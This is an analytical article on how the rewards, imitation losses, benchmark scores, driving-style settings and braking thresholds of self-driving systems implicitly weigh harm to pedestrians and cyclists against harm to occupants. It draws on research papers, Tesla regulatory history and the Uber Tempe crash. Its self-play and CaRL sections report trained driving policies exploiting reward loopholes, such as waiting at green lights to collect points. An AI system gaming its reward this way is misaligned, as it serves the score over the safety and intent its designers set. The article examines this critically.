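The training program raises the multiplier λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty for a collision should be. But this doesn't change the harm weight if the constraint counts hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a wall. A developer could set separate limits for harm inside and outside the car. Each limit would have its own multiplier, and the ratio between the two at the end of training would be an implicit weight that nobody had chosen.

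Other limits apply after training. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a system in which a learned policy proposes several paths and a separate layer, Guardrails, screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. Such a layer can reject a path with a predicted collision, but the choice among the paths that pass still depends on the policy's learned preferences and on how the planner ranks them.

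### Crashing or staying parked

In 2021, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. For nine, they could calculate the return for three simple trips. In one the car arrives safely, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank staying parked above a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash higher, although one of these was for a racing game. Four of the nine give these returns:

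| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Implicit affordances (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Occluded intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward, published with a widely used driving simulator of the same name, gives one point per metre of progress. On the scale Knox and colleagues used, total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, which is what the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes therefore still gains about 500 points.

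For the two reward functions that passed this check, Knox and colleagues found the *indifference point*, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If *p* is the chance of arriving safely, then at that point

*p* × G(arrive) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash) = G(parked).

The occluded-intersection reward gives 1 point for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway costs 10 + 0.1 = 10.1. A parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds and loses 1 point. The equation becomes

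0.8*p* − 10.1 × (1 − *p*) = −1,

so *p* = 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. That is about five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car would cover roughly 110 metres per collision, counting half a crossing for the crash itself. Any policy that drives farther than that between collisions scores better than leaving the car parked.

The other reward function, from an earlier version of Cai and Hsu's system, used the same speed-squared penalty. Its indifference point was one collision per 1.02 km, the strictest of the nine. A car could still crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and score no worse than if it had stayed parked.

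That estimate corresponds to a crash about every 2,000 km. For the occluded-intersection reward to require even that much caution, each crash would have to cancel out the gains from 100,000 crossings. Each crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

Small penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. All eight research groups that answered their questions about reward design had instead adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

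The nine reward functions date from 2017 to 2020 and come from research projects in simulation, so they are poor evidence about cars on the road today. The check also measures caution about collisions in general, so a reward function could pass it and still give a pedestrian's harm a weight of 0.2.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths, which would address both problems. At the Department of Transportation's current figure of $1.4 million for a serious injury, a 50 percent risk of such an injury to the pedestrian would cost about $700,000, and a 10 percent risk to the occupant would cost $140,000. The harm weight would be 1, and the collision penalties would be in the same units as fuel and time.

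### Self-play with adjustable rewards

More recent systems train on far more simulated driving. In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulation and learn from their encounters with each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. Their simulator, Gigaflow, gives each road user 1 point for every waypoint or destination it reaches and subtracts

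α + 0.1 × speed in m/s

when it collides with a vehicle or pedestrian. At the start of each training run through a scene, the simulator draws a random α between 0 and 3 for each road user. It also varies the penalties for leaving the road (0 to 3), crossing a stop line at a red light (0 to 1) and harsh acceleration (0 to 0.1). The policy receives these numbers as inputs, so an operator can later make the same network drive boldly or cautiously by entering different values.

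At 50 km/h, a collision subtracts between 1.4 and 4.4 points from the reward, whether the car hits a pedestrian or another vehicle. Raising α makes the policy more cautious about both, but an operator has no setting for pedestrians alone. A setting based on injury would be hard to add because the simulator detects collisions without simulating their physics. A pedestrian in Gigaflow is a road user with a small footprint and the same steering model as a car. *TerraZero* (2026), a later self-play project, lists this shared steering model among Gigaflow's limitations.

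The indifference-point method also works here, with waiting in place of staying parked. Gigaflow discounts later rewards by 0.1 percent per step of 0.3 seconds, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of the next destination by about 3.3 percent. Suppose the car could avoid that wait by pulling out at 5 m/s, and that in a collision it would lose the destination reward and also receive the penalty. At the most cautious setting in training, with α at 3, it would lose 4.5 points in total in a crash. Pulling out then has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below about 0.7 percent. With α at 0, the threshold is about 2.2 percent.

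An indifference point shows how much crash risk a reward would tolerate to save time, such as 0.7 percent to save ten seconds. A human driver who took that risk at every opportunity would crash constantly, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy, on a cautious setting, drove an average of 3 million km in self-play before colliding or leaving the road. The number of crashes also depends on how often the policy has to choose between risk and delay, and a skilled policy can usually keep both low. The weight given to a collision matters most when it cannot, such as when passing a cyclist with a truck coming.

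The test conditions were also favourable, because every other road user was a copy of the same policy. *SPACeR* (2025) points out that policies trained alongside copies of themselves can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate with people. It adds a reward for matching the predictions of a model of human driving, which also rewards whatever trade-offs human drivers make.

Adjustable rewards let users choose the trade-off when they run a policy. *CounterPlay* (2026), for example, compares its policy with others under a "normal" reward profile taken from a benchmark. The same policy could produce different results under another profile, so a published collision rate describes a policy under particular settings.

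Terms missing from the reward also affect how a policy drives. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a detailed map of a real city. They confirmed that changing the reward settings changed the driving style as intended. But their policies scored below Gigaflow's on two benchmarks, partly because they exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Stop signs protect people crossing the road, but the reward encouraged the policies to protect those people only through the collision penalty.

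### A reward for finishing the route

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead removes most of the reward terms. The car earns points only for progress along its route, up to 100 for the whole trip. Speeding or an uncomfortable manoeuvre multiplies the progress reward by a factor below 1. Colliding or running a red light ends the trip and subtracts one point.

They made this change because detailed rewards create loopholes. An older reward called Roach gave the car points for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Some policies trained on it learned to wait at green lights, because the light would soon turn red and they could collect more points by standing still.

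In CaRL, a collision lowers the total reward mainly because the car can make no further progress. Training discounts later rewards by 1 percent per tenth of a second, so progress more than about ten seconds ahead matters little. On a 1 km training route at the policy's average speed of 16 km/h, the discounted value of future progress is about 4.6 points. With the extra one-point penalty, a collision loses the car about 5.6 points, equal to the reward for 56 metres of progress. The loss is the same for hitting a pedestrian or a wall, and it is smaller when the car is stuck in traffic because the car would have made less progress anyway.

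Even so, CaRL rarely hit pedestrians. On a demanding CARLA test, it had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.01 and a vehicle collision rate of 0.36, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach. Its overall score was 64, compared with Roach's 22. A policy that avoids nearly all collisions also avoids hitting nearly all pedestrians, whatever the harm weight. A flat penalty is therefore less dangerous in a policy that drives well than in one that drives badly, though it would still favour occupants in the remaining trade-offs.

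### How benchmarks score collisions

Researchers compare driving policies with *benchmarks*, standard sets of simulated situations with a scoring formula. Version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for every infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. On an otherwise perfect trip, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score from 100 to 50, and hitting a wall lowers it to 65.

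With the injury risks used above, the pedestrian's harm weight in this score is (50 / 0.50) / (35 / 0.10), or 0.29. Changing CARLA's pedestrian factor alone could not raise the weight to 1, because the score deducts so many points for hitting a wall. Even if a car lost all 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, the weight would be only 0.57. Because the factors multiply, hitting a second pedestrian deducts only 25 more points. Running a red light deducts 30 points even if nobody is near, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe as nearly the same penalty as hitting another vehicle.

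nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, uses a different formula:

score = (product of pass-or-fail checks) × (weighted average of driving quality).

The checks include driving in the right direction, staying on the road and avoiding at-fault collisions. An at-fault collision with a person or vehicle reduces the score to zero. The weighted average assigns weights of 5 each to progress and time to collision, 4 to respecting the speed limit and 2 to comfort. Running a red light does not lower the score.

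NAVSIM, which scores short planned paths against recorded scenes, adapts nuPlan's formula. Its first version averages progress, time to collision and comfort, weighted 5:5:2. An at-fault collision with a pedestrian or vehicle again gives a score of zero, and one with a static object halves the score. Assuming the same injury risks as before, this gives harm to a pedestrian 0.4 times the weight of harm to an occupant whose car hits a solid barrier. The benchmarks don't distinguish between collisions that score zero, so an at-fault tap on another car's bumper gets the same score as killing a pedestrian.

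A count of collisions also doesn't measure how hard the car hits. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model called DrivoR, one trained through self-play and one trained to imitate people. The imitation-trained version did better in the benchmark's hardest tests, which the paper attributes to a less safe driving style. Its collisions occurred at an average of 5.27 m/s (19 km/h), compared with 1.95 m/s (7 km/h) for the self-play version. At the same mass, a car moving at the higher speed has about seven times as much kinetic energy.

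### Training on the score

If researchers judge policies by a benchmark, it is natural to train on its score too. Jaeger and colleagues tried this with nuPlan. They replaced CaRL's simple reward with one that combined progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in nuPlan's own proportions, and doubled the amount of training. These are the results in traffic that follows recorded paths, where higher is better:

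| Measure | Simple reward | Reward tuned to nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 91.25 | 93.87 |
| No at-fault collisions | 97.36 | 97.23 |
| Staying on the road | 99.28 | 100.00 |
| Time to collision | 92.04 | 93.47 |
| Progress | 94.44 | 96.14 |
| Speed limit | 98.74 | 98.41 |
| Comfort | 89.09 | 97.14 |

The tuned policy's overall score rose by 2.6 points, passing that of the best rule-based planner. The collision measure did not improve. Its fall of 0.13 is equivalent to one or two more scenarios with a collision out of 1,118, too few to count as a real change. The largest gain was in comfort, which only passengers feel. Someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that the tuned policy was safer for everyone.

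Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend this reward for general use. In early tests with CARLA, it made driving worse because a car that never moves gets the maximum score for speed, comfort and time to collision. nuPlan starts each scenario with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so the policy can't settle into standing still.

Developers can also optimise for a score through their choice of training data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports its best overall score on the second version of NAVSIM, 54.7, for a model trained on data selected for paths that score well on that benchmark. The result shows that the selection worked, but it is weaker evidence of how safely the model would drive under any other measure.

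### Leaving out other people's mistakes

nuPlan's restriction to at-fault collisions has a good reason behind it. Simulated road users often behave in ways that no driver could handle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions their policy had in 44,097 scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic. In about 56 percent, other simulated vehicles did something unavoidable, such as swerving straight into the car. In another 42 percent, the scenario began with the car already overlapping someone, typically a pedestrian. They considered only five collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. A benchmark that counted all 187 would mostly measure its own errors.

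In training, though, the same rule removes any reward for preventing a collision that someone else would cause. nuPlan doesn't count a collision as the car's fault when the car is stationary or another vehicle hits it from behind. Suppose a car can brake late and hard, with a 0.5 percent chance that the motorcycle behind hits it, or brake early, which lowers the chance to 0.1 percent but takes one second longer. CARLA counts a rear-end collision against the car, so a reward copied from CARLA could favor early braking. A reward copied from nuPlan would include no penalty for the collision in either case. Unless the comfort term discourages hard braking, the policy would brake late, making the motorcycle five times as likely to hit the car.

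In such a crash, harm to the motorcyclist and to the car's own passengers has a weight of zero. This is the most extreme form of the discount for people who create danger, and it is cruder than anything Kauppinen proposed. It applies to a rider who had no time to react as well as to a reckless one. It could also teach a car to stop in a bad place, such as across a junction, because a collision while the car is stationary would count as somebody else's fault.

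The missing collisions can make up much of the total. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) lists at-fault collisions and all collisions separately for policies trained with different numbers of maps. These two used no human driving data:

| Maps used in self-play | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

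An at-fault score leaves out half of all collisions for the policy trained on 50,000 maps and nearly two-thirds for the other. The other policy has fewer at-fault collisions, so a developer choosing by that score would pick it even though it has more collisions overall. The margins of error are about half a percentage point, so the difference in at-fault collisions could be due to chance, and the difference in all collisions is only somewhat more certain.

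## Weights learned by imitating human drivers

Many driving systems learn from recordings of people driving instead of from rewards and penalties. In *imitation learning*, the training program gives the policy the sensor data from one moment of a human's drive, then adjusts the policy so that its planned path is closer to the one the human took. The developer doesn't have to set a penalty for collisions. Any trade-off between harm to occupants and harm to other people comes from the recorded drivers, the choice of recordings and how the program compares the two paths.

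### A loss that measures distance

The *loss* is the number that training tries to lower. *CarPLAN* (2026), a planner tested on the nuPlan benchmark, has a typical one. Its main part is

L_plan = L1_smooth(Y, Ŷ) + CrossEntropy(C, Ĉ),

where Y is the recorded path and Ŷ the planned one. In the usual form of the first term, an error of *e* metres costs ½*e*² up to one metre and *e* − ½ beyond that. The second term trains the planner, which proposes several paths, to give the right one the best score. CarPLAN's other terms teach it the positions of surrounding objects relative to the car and balance the work between parts of the network. None of them depends on what a collision would do to anyone.

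Suppose a recorded driver passes 1.5 metres from a cyclist and later stops one metre short of a pedestrian. The table shows the first term at a single point on the path.

| Error in the planned path | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m towards the cyclist | Gap of 1.0 m | 0.125 |
| 0.5 m away from the cyclist | Gap of 2.0 m | 0.125 |
| 0.5 m towards an empty verge | No effect on anyone | 0.125 |
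| Stops 2 m too early | 3 m from the pedestrian | 1.5 |
| Stops 2 m too late | Hits the pedestrian | 1.5 |

*DriveDPO* (2025) makes the same criticism of squared error, another common loss. If the human driver brakes hard, a planned path that runs ahead of the human's may end in a rear-end collision, while one that lags behind tends to be safe. Squared error penalizes both equally if they deviate by the same distance.

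The loss doesn't favour occupants either. Half a metre of error towards an oncoming truck also gives a loss of 0.125, so the harm weight in the formula is undefined rather than zero.

Squared error also causes problems where drivers disagree, because the path that minimises it is the average of the recorded paths. If half the drivers stay behind a cyclist and half move two metres to the left to overtake, the average path, which no driver took, is one metre to the left and clips the cyclist. Planners that propose several paths largely avoid this. Even so, *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that a planner trained by imitation closely matched human paths but still frequently collided or left the drivable area.

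Dangerous moments are also too rare to have much influence on training. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a near miss with a pedestrian, and the policy's path is off by 2 metres in every such clip. This adds 0.00015 to the average loss, as much as a 1.7 cm error in every clip would.

### Choosing the clips

A developer can change the balance by giving some clips more influence. *DRIFT* (2026) gives extra weight to short paths, which come from slow or congested driving. Cars tend to drive slowly where there are pedestrians, so this probably also gives more weight to encounters with them.

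*Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) adds more drivers to copy by using the paths of other cars that the recording vehicle observed. It selects paths by how much the car's heading changes, to get more varied manoeuvres than driving straight ahead. The extra paths reduced collisions in tests on nuPlan, and a policy trained this way on a tenth of the data remained competitive. But a car that swings wide around a cyclist and a car that cuts across one both change heading, so the selection rule doesn't distinguish considerate drivers from aggressive ones.

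Developers can also filter out bad driving, and the engineer who writes the filter decides what counts as bad. A filter that kept only smooth driving would remove clips of inattentive drivers braking late, but it would also remove the clips most needed for training, in which attentive drivers make an emergency stop for a child.

### How people drive around pedestrians and cyclists

For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) sent six trained men, three Black and three white, to a marked crosswalk without signals in downtown Portland, Oregon. Observers counted the cars that passed before one yielded. In 88 trials with 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black pedestrians as the white pedestrians, and the Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer.

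Adkins told the Indianapolis Recorder that the study was not very large and that the team was surprised by how quickly the difference became statistically significant. Each man made only about 15 crossings, so differences between the six men could explain part of the gap.

*Walking While Black* (Kahn, 2017) summarises a follow-up study at another Portland junction, which included women and found a similar pattern. The trials began before the city had painted the crossing. Although Oregon law treats every intersection as a crossing, a car stopped in only about 18 percent of those early trials, and the first car stopped in fewer than 3 percent. After the city added markings and signs, more drivers stopped, but not equally for everyone. More cars passed Black men in particular. When the pedestrian was Black, drivers also stopped closer to them, and more often past the stop line, which was about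 three metres back from the intersection.

A driver who doesn't stop for a pedestrian mainly saves time. These studies therefore show how people weigh a stranger's safety and delay against their own convenience, which is different from weighing one person's injury against another's.

Passing a cyclist can involve both trade-offs. Ben Beck and colleagues (2019) fitted sensors to the bicycles of 60 cyclists in Melbourne and recorded 18,527 passes by motor vehicles. The median gap was 1.73 metres, and about one pass in 17 left less than a metre. In an earlier British study of more than 2,300 passes, psychologist Ian Walker rode an instrumented bicycle and found that drivers left him more room when he wore a long wig and less when he wore a helmet. Later researchers disputed the helmet result.

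How much of this a policy learns depends on its design. Training it to minimise absolute error pulls its path towards the median driver's, so a few careless drivers hardly affect it. A planner that learns the whole spread of human paths could learn the close passes too. At the Melbourne rate, about 5.9% of its passes would be within a metre.

A planner that receives only each pedestrian's position, speed and type cannot respond to skin colour directly, so it would learn drivers' average willingness to yield. A system that learns to drive directly from camera images could learn to yield differently by race, even if it detected everyone equally well. The Portland studies are a good reason to test for this, but they aren't evidence that any car does it.

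### Human values and average conduct

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, defended learning from people by arguing that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. His example was a car that can either drive through a large puddle or go around it by entering the oncoming lane.

Software that imitates human drivers can learn responses to situations that engineers could never list in full. People slow down, for example, when a ball rolls into the road or a cyclist glances over their shoulder. Recordings of human driving also contain thousands of decisions about lane position, where traffic law and most ethical rules give little guidance.

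But typical driving isn't a standard of care. Recordings show how often drivers leave a cyclist a metre of room, but not whether a metre is enough. At the unpainted Portland crossing, a car that copied the typical driver would have failed to yield nearly every time. British law and the draft UN regulation both refer to a careful and competent driver, which rules out some common habits. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* similarly describes a car's task in terms of obligations to all road users and to its passengers.

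The drivers' recorded choices show what risks to pedestrians they will accept while driving. The same people might choose differently if they were on foot.

Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues for questioning the engineers who choose a system's objectives rather than treating the vehicle as if it had moral duties. For a car trained to imitate human drivers, the useful questions would be which drivers the company recorded, which clips it discarded, and what else it added to the training.

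### Corrections and who supplies the judgement

Developers often add a penalty for collisions to imitation training. After imitation training, ReCogDrive trains its planner further on the NAVSIM benchmark, using the benchmark's score as the reward and an imitation term to stabilise the policy. The reward therefore reflects the benchmark designers' judgement, including the low weight that the score implies for harm to pedestrians. DRIFT makes a narrower correction by adding a fixed penalty for any point outside the road, which does not protect cyclists on the road.

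*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) separates the effects of three training terms. A planner trained only to rank safe paths above unsafe ones ordered about 81 percent of pairs correctly. Adding a term for choosing human-like manoeuvres brought its paths closer to human ones but did not by itself reduce collisions. Combining both with a third term, which refines the chosen path, worked best. A developer who measures only how closely a planner matches human driving could therefore fail to notice that its safety is not improving.

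DriveDPO trains on pairs of paths, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Its preferences come from scoring rules, but people can supply them too, by watching two clips and choosing the better one. A standard model of such choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R is the reward that training infers for each path. If R is −k × (occupant's harm + *w* × cyclist's harm), the choices reveal the harm weight *w*. The factor k measures how strongly people's choices follow the difference in harm.

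In the first worked example, path A has an expected harm of 1.0 thousandths for the occupant and 4.0 for the cyclist, and path B has 2.5 and 2.0, so R_A − R_B = k(1.5 − 2*w*). To find k, the developer needs another pair of clips in which only the occupant's harm differs. If that harm differs by 1.5 and 80 percent of people choose the safer clip, then 1.5k = ln(0.8 / 0.2) and k is 0.92. If 60 percent of a group of passengers prefer path A, then k(1.5 − 2*w*) = ln(0.6 / 0.4), and *w* is 0.53. If only 25 percent of a group of cyclists prefer path A, and k is the same for them, *w* is 1.34.

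The choice of raters can matter more than any part of the algorithm. Passengers can complain about a ride and safety drivers can file reports, but a cyclist who felt a car pass too close usually has no way to give the developer feedback for training. At little extra cost, a developer could ask cyclists to rank clips filmed from the roadside.

Takeovers have the same bias. When a person supervising the car grabs the wheel, the developer can treat the preceding seconds as bad driving and the correction as good driving. But people take over only when they notice a problem that bothers them. Suppose supervisors take over in half of all near misses with trucks and in a tenth of equally dangerous near misses with cyclists. If each takeover counts the same, a near miss with a cyclist influences training a fifth as much, on average, as one with a truck.

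Many drivers' takeovers from self-driving software have little to do with danger. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), Tesla owners commonly take over because the speed is unsuitable. A policy trained on those corrections would learn how fast owners like to travel.

Developers can also infer a reward from recorded driving, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It can use the same formula, with drivers' actual choices in place of ratings. An engineer can then read the inferred weight and change it, say from 0.5 to 1, which plain imitation doesn't allow. But the method usually assumes drivers know the risks. As with a planner, an underestimated danger looks like a low harm weight, so a driver who didn't see a cyclist will seem to give no weight to harming them.

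### Driving styles that the user selects

Some cars let the person inside choose how assertively the software drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, has offered such settings for years. An early "Assertive" mode followed the car in front more closely and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature*.

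Some settings also let the car roll through all-way stops, as many human drivers do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists the conditions, including a speed below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), good visibility and no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars detected nearby. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from the feature, but in January 2022 it recalled the 53,822 vehicles that NHTSA listed as potentially affected. The feature saved occupants a few seconds at each junction while putting most of the risk on anyone the software failed to detect.

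In 2025 Tesla removed the maximum-speed setting and introduced five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". IT之家 reports that the profiles control both speed and how often the car overtakes or changes lanes, and that their behaviour can change noticeably between software updates. Elluswamy has rejected calls to bring the speed setting back. Tesla is training the system to suit its occupants' preferences, so the human values in his earlier argument have become, at least in part, those preferences.

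Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" from its Mad Max mode, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode in October 2025 and said the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles.

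Holding drivers responsible gives them a reason to choose a slower profile, since they pay the fines. This works less well when drivers can select a style but not a speed, and when an update can change how the car drives in that style.

In Europe, Tesla has instead offered a "Speed Offset", which let drivers set a margin of up to 50 percent above the limit, and a function that adapts the car's speed to surrounding traffic. The table shows how an offset can change the outcome in a 30 km/h zone when a pedestrian steps out 8.5 metres ahead and the car starts braking at 8 m/s² after half a second. The injury risks are estimates from Monfort and Mueller's curve.

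| Offset | Speed | Time to travel 1 km | Speed at impact | Pedestrian's risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 km/h | 120 s | Stops just in time | None |
| 10% | 33 km/h | 109 s | 17 km/h | 5–6% |
| 50% | 45 km/h | 80 s | 39 km/h | About 30% |

The occupants gain up to 40 seconds per kilometre, while the pedestrian takes on almost all the added risk in this kind of crash.

European authorities have disagreed about whether to allow this. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and other countries followed. That same April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote that EU members should reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Officials in Estonia and Denmark pointed out that the driver remains responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026).

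In September a Belgian road-safety group published tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving from around Brussels. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, reported that the car exceeded the limit in 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, reported that it also tried to overtake cyclists where that was illegal. Days later, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on governments to reject both speed functions.

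*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla then asked to reduce the maximum offset to 10 percent, and that RDW agreed on 3 November. The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany had made its support conditional on the 10 percent cap and a new name for the system. In Europe, Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving.

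Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the EU committee will meet on 15 December, and according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), it may vote then. Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

It is easier to cap a setting than to limit everything a learned policy does. In *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), two RDW officials say that binding an end-to-end system to specific limits is sometimes impractical. EU law allows an exemption for such technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the normal rules require. Because this requirement concerns overall safety, meeting it may not show whether a particular driving style shifts risk from occupants to pedestrians.

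A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible, and the company sets its driving style. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency must decide whether to open a full investigation.

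## Detection and braking thresholds as hidden weights

Pedestrians and cyclists can affect a planner's choice only if the perception software detects them, and that software is rarely certain. A shape at the roadside could be a child or a bin, and the car may have to start braking before the software has identified it. The probability threshold for braking acts as a weight on harm to people outside the car, even if the engineer who set it was only trying to prevent false alarms.

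### The braking rule

Suppose the car estimates a probability *p* that a person is in its path. Needless braking has a cost C_false, and failing to brake for a real person has a cost C_miss. A car that brakes has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and one that doesn't has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Braking is therefore better when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Counting the pedestrian's harm at half lowers the ratio to 500 and raises the threshold to about 0.2 percent. If the true ratio is 1,000 but a car waits to brake until *p* reaches 1 percent, its threshold implies a ratio of only 99, which means the pedestrian's harm has a weight of about 0.1.

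*InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026), which describes a tool for monitoring detectors during training, notes that missing a pedestrian is typically worse than a false alarm but doesn't estimate how much worse. The official US value of a 50 percent risk of a serious injury is about $700,000. If a miss carries that risk and is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the stop is equivalent to a $700 loss. Suppose instead that one needless stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash with a 1 percent chance of a serious injury. The expected injury cost is then $14 per needless stop, and the braking threshold falls to 0.002 percent.

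A car with such a low threshold would brake constantly. Even at a threshold of 0.1 percent, only about one in every 1,000 borderline cases would involve a real person. Passengers would hate the ride and might stop using the car, and those effects also belong in C_false. But the car can also ease off the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop. This has little downside, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability, provided that a small reduction in speed would help.

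### Who bears each error

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian. Needless braking can hurt the car's occupants, especially standing passengers in a shuttle, and anyone following too closely to stop. The harm weight *w* applies to the people behind as well as to the pedestrian. If needless braking costs the occupants *a* and the people behind *b*, and a miss costs the pedestrian *m*, the threshold is

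(*a* + *w*·*b*) / (*a* + *w*·*b* + *w*·*m*).

With *m* at 1,000 and *a* and *b* adding up to 1, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 has these effects:

| Who bears the cost of needless braking | Threshold at *w* = 1 | Threshold at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants only | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Half each | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| People behind only | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A high threshold may partly protect a motorcyclist behind the car, so it does not always mean the developer favours occupants. Little public data exists on how often needless braking injures anyone, and NHTSA's request for such data is still open.

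### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

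| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
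| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software did not use the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered people who did, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

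At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but did not alert the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres.

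After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

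Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

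### How much of the crash a harm weight explains

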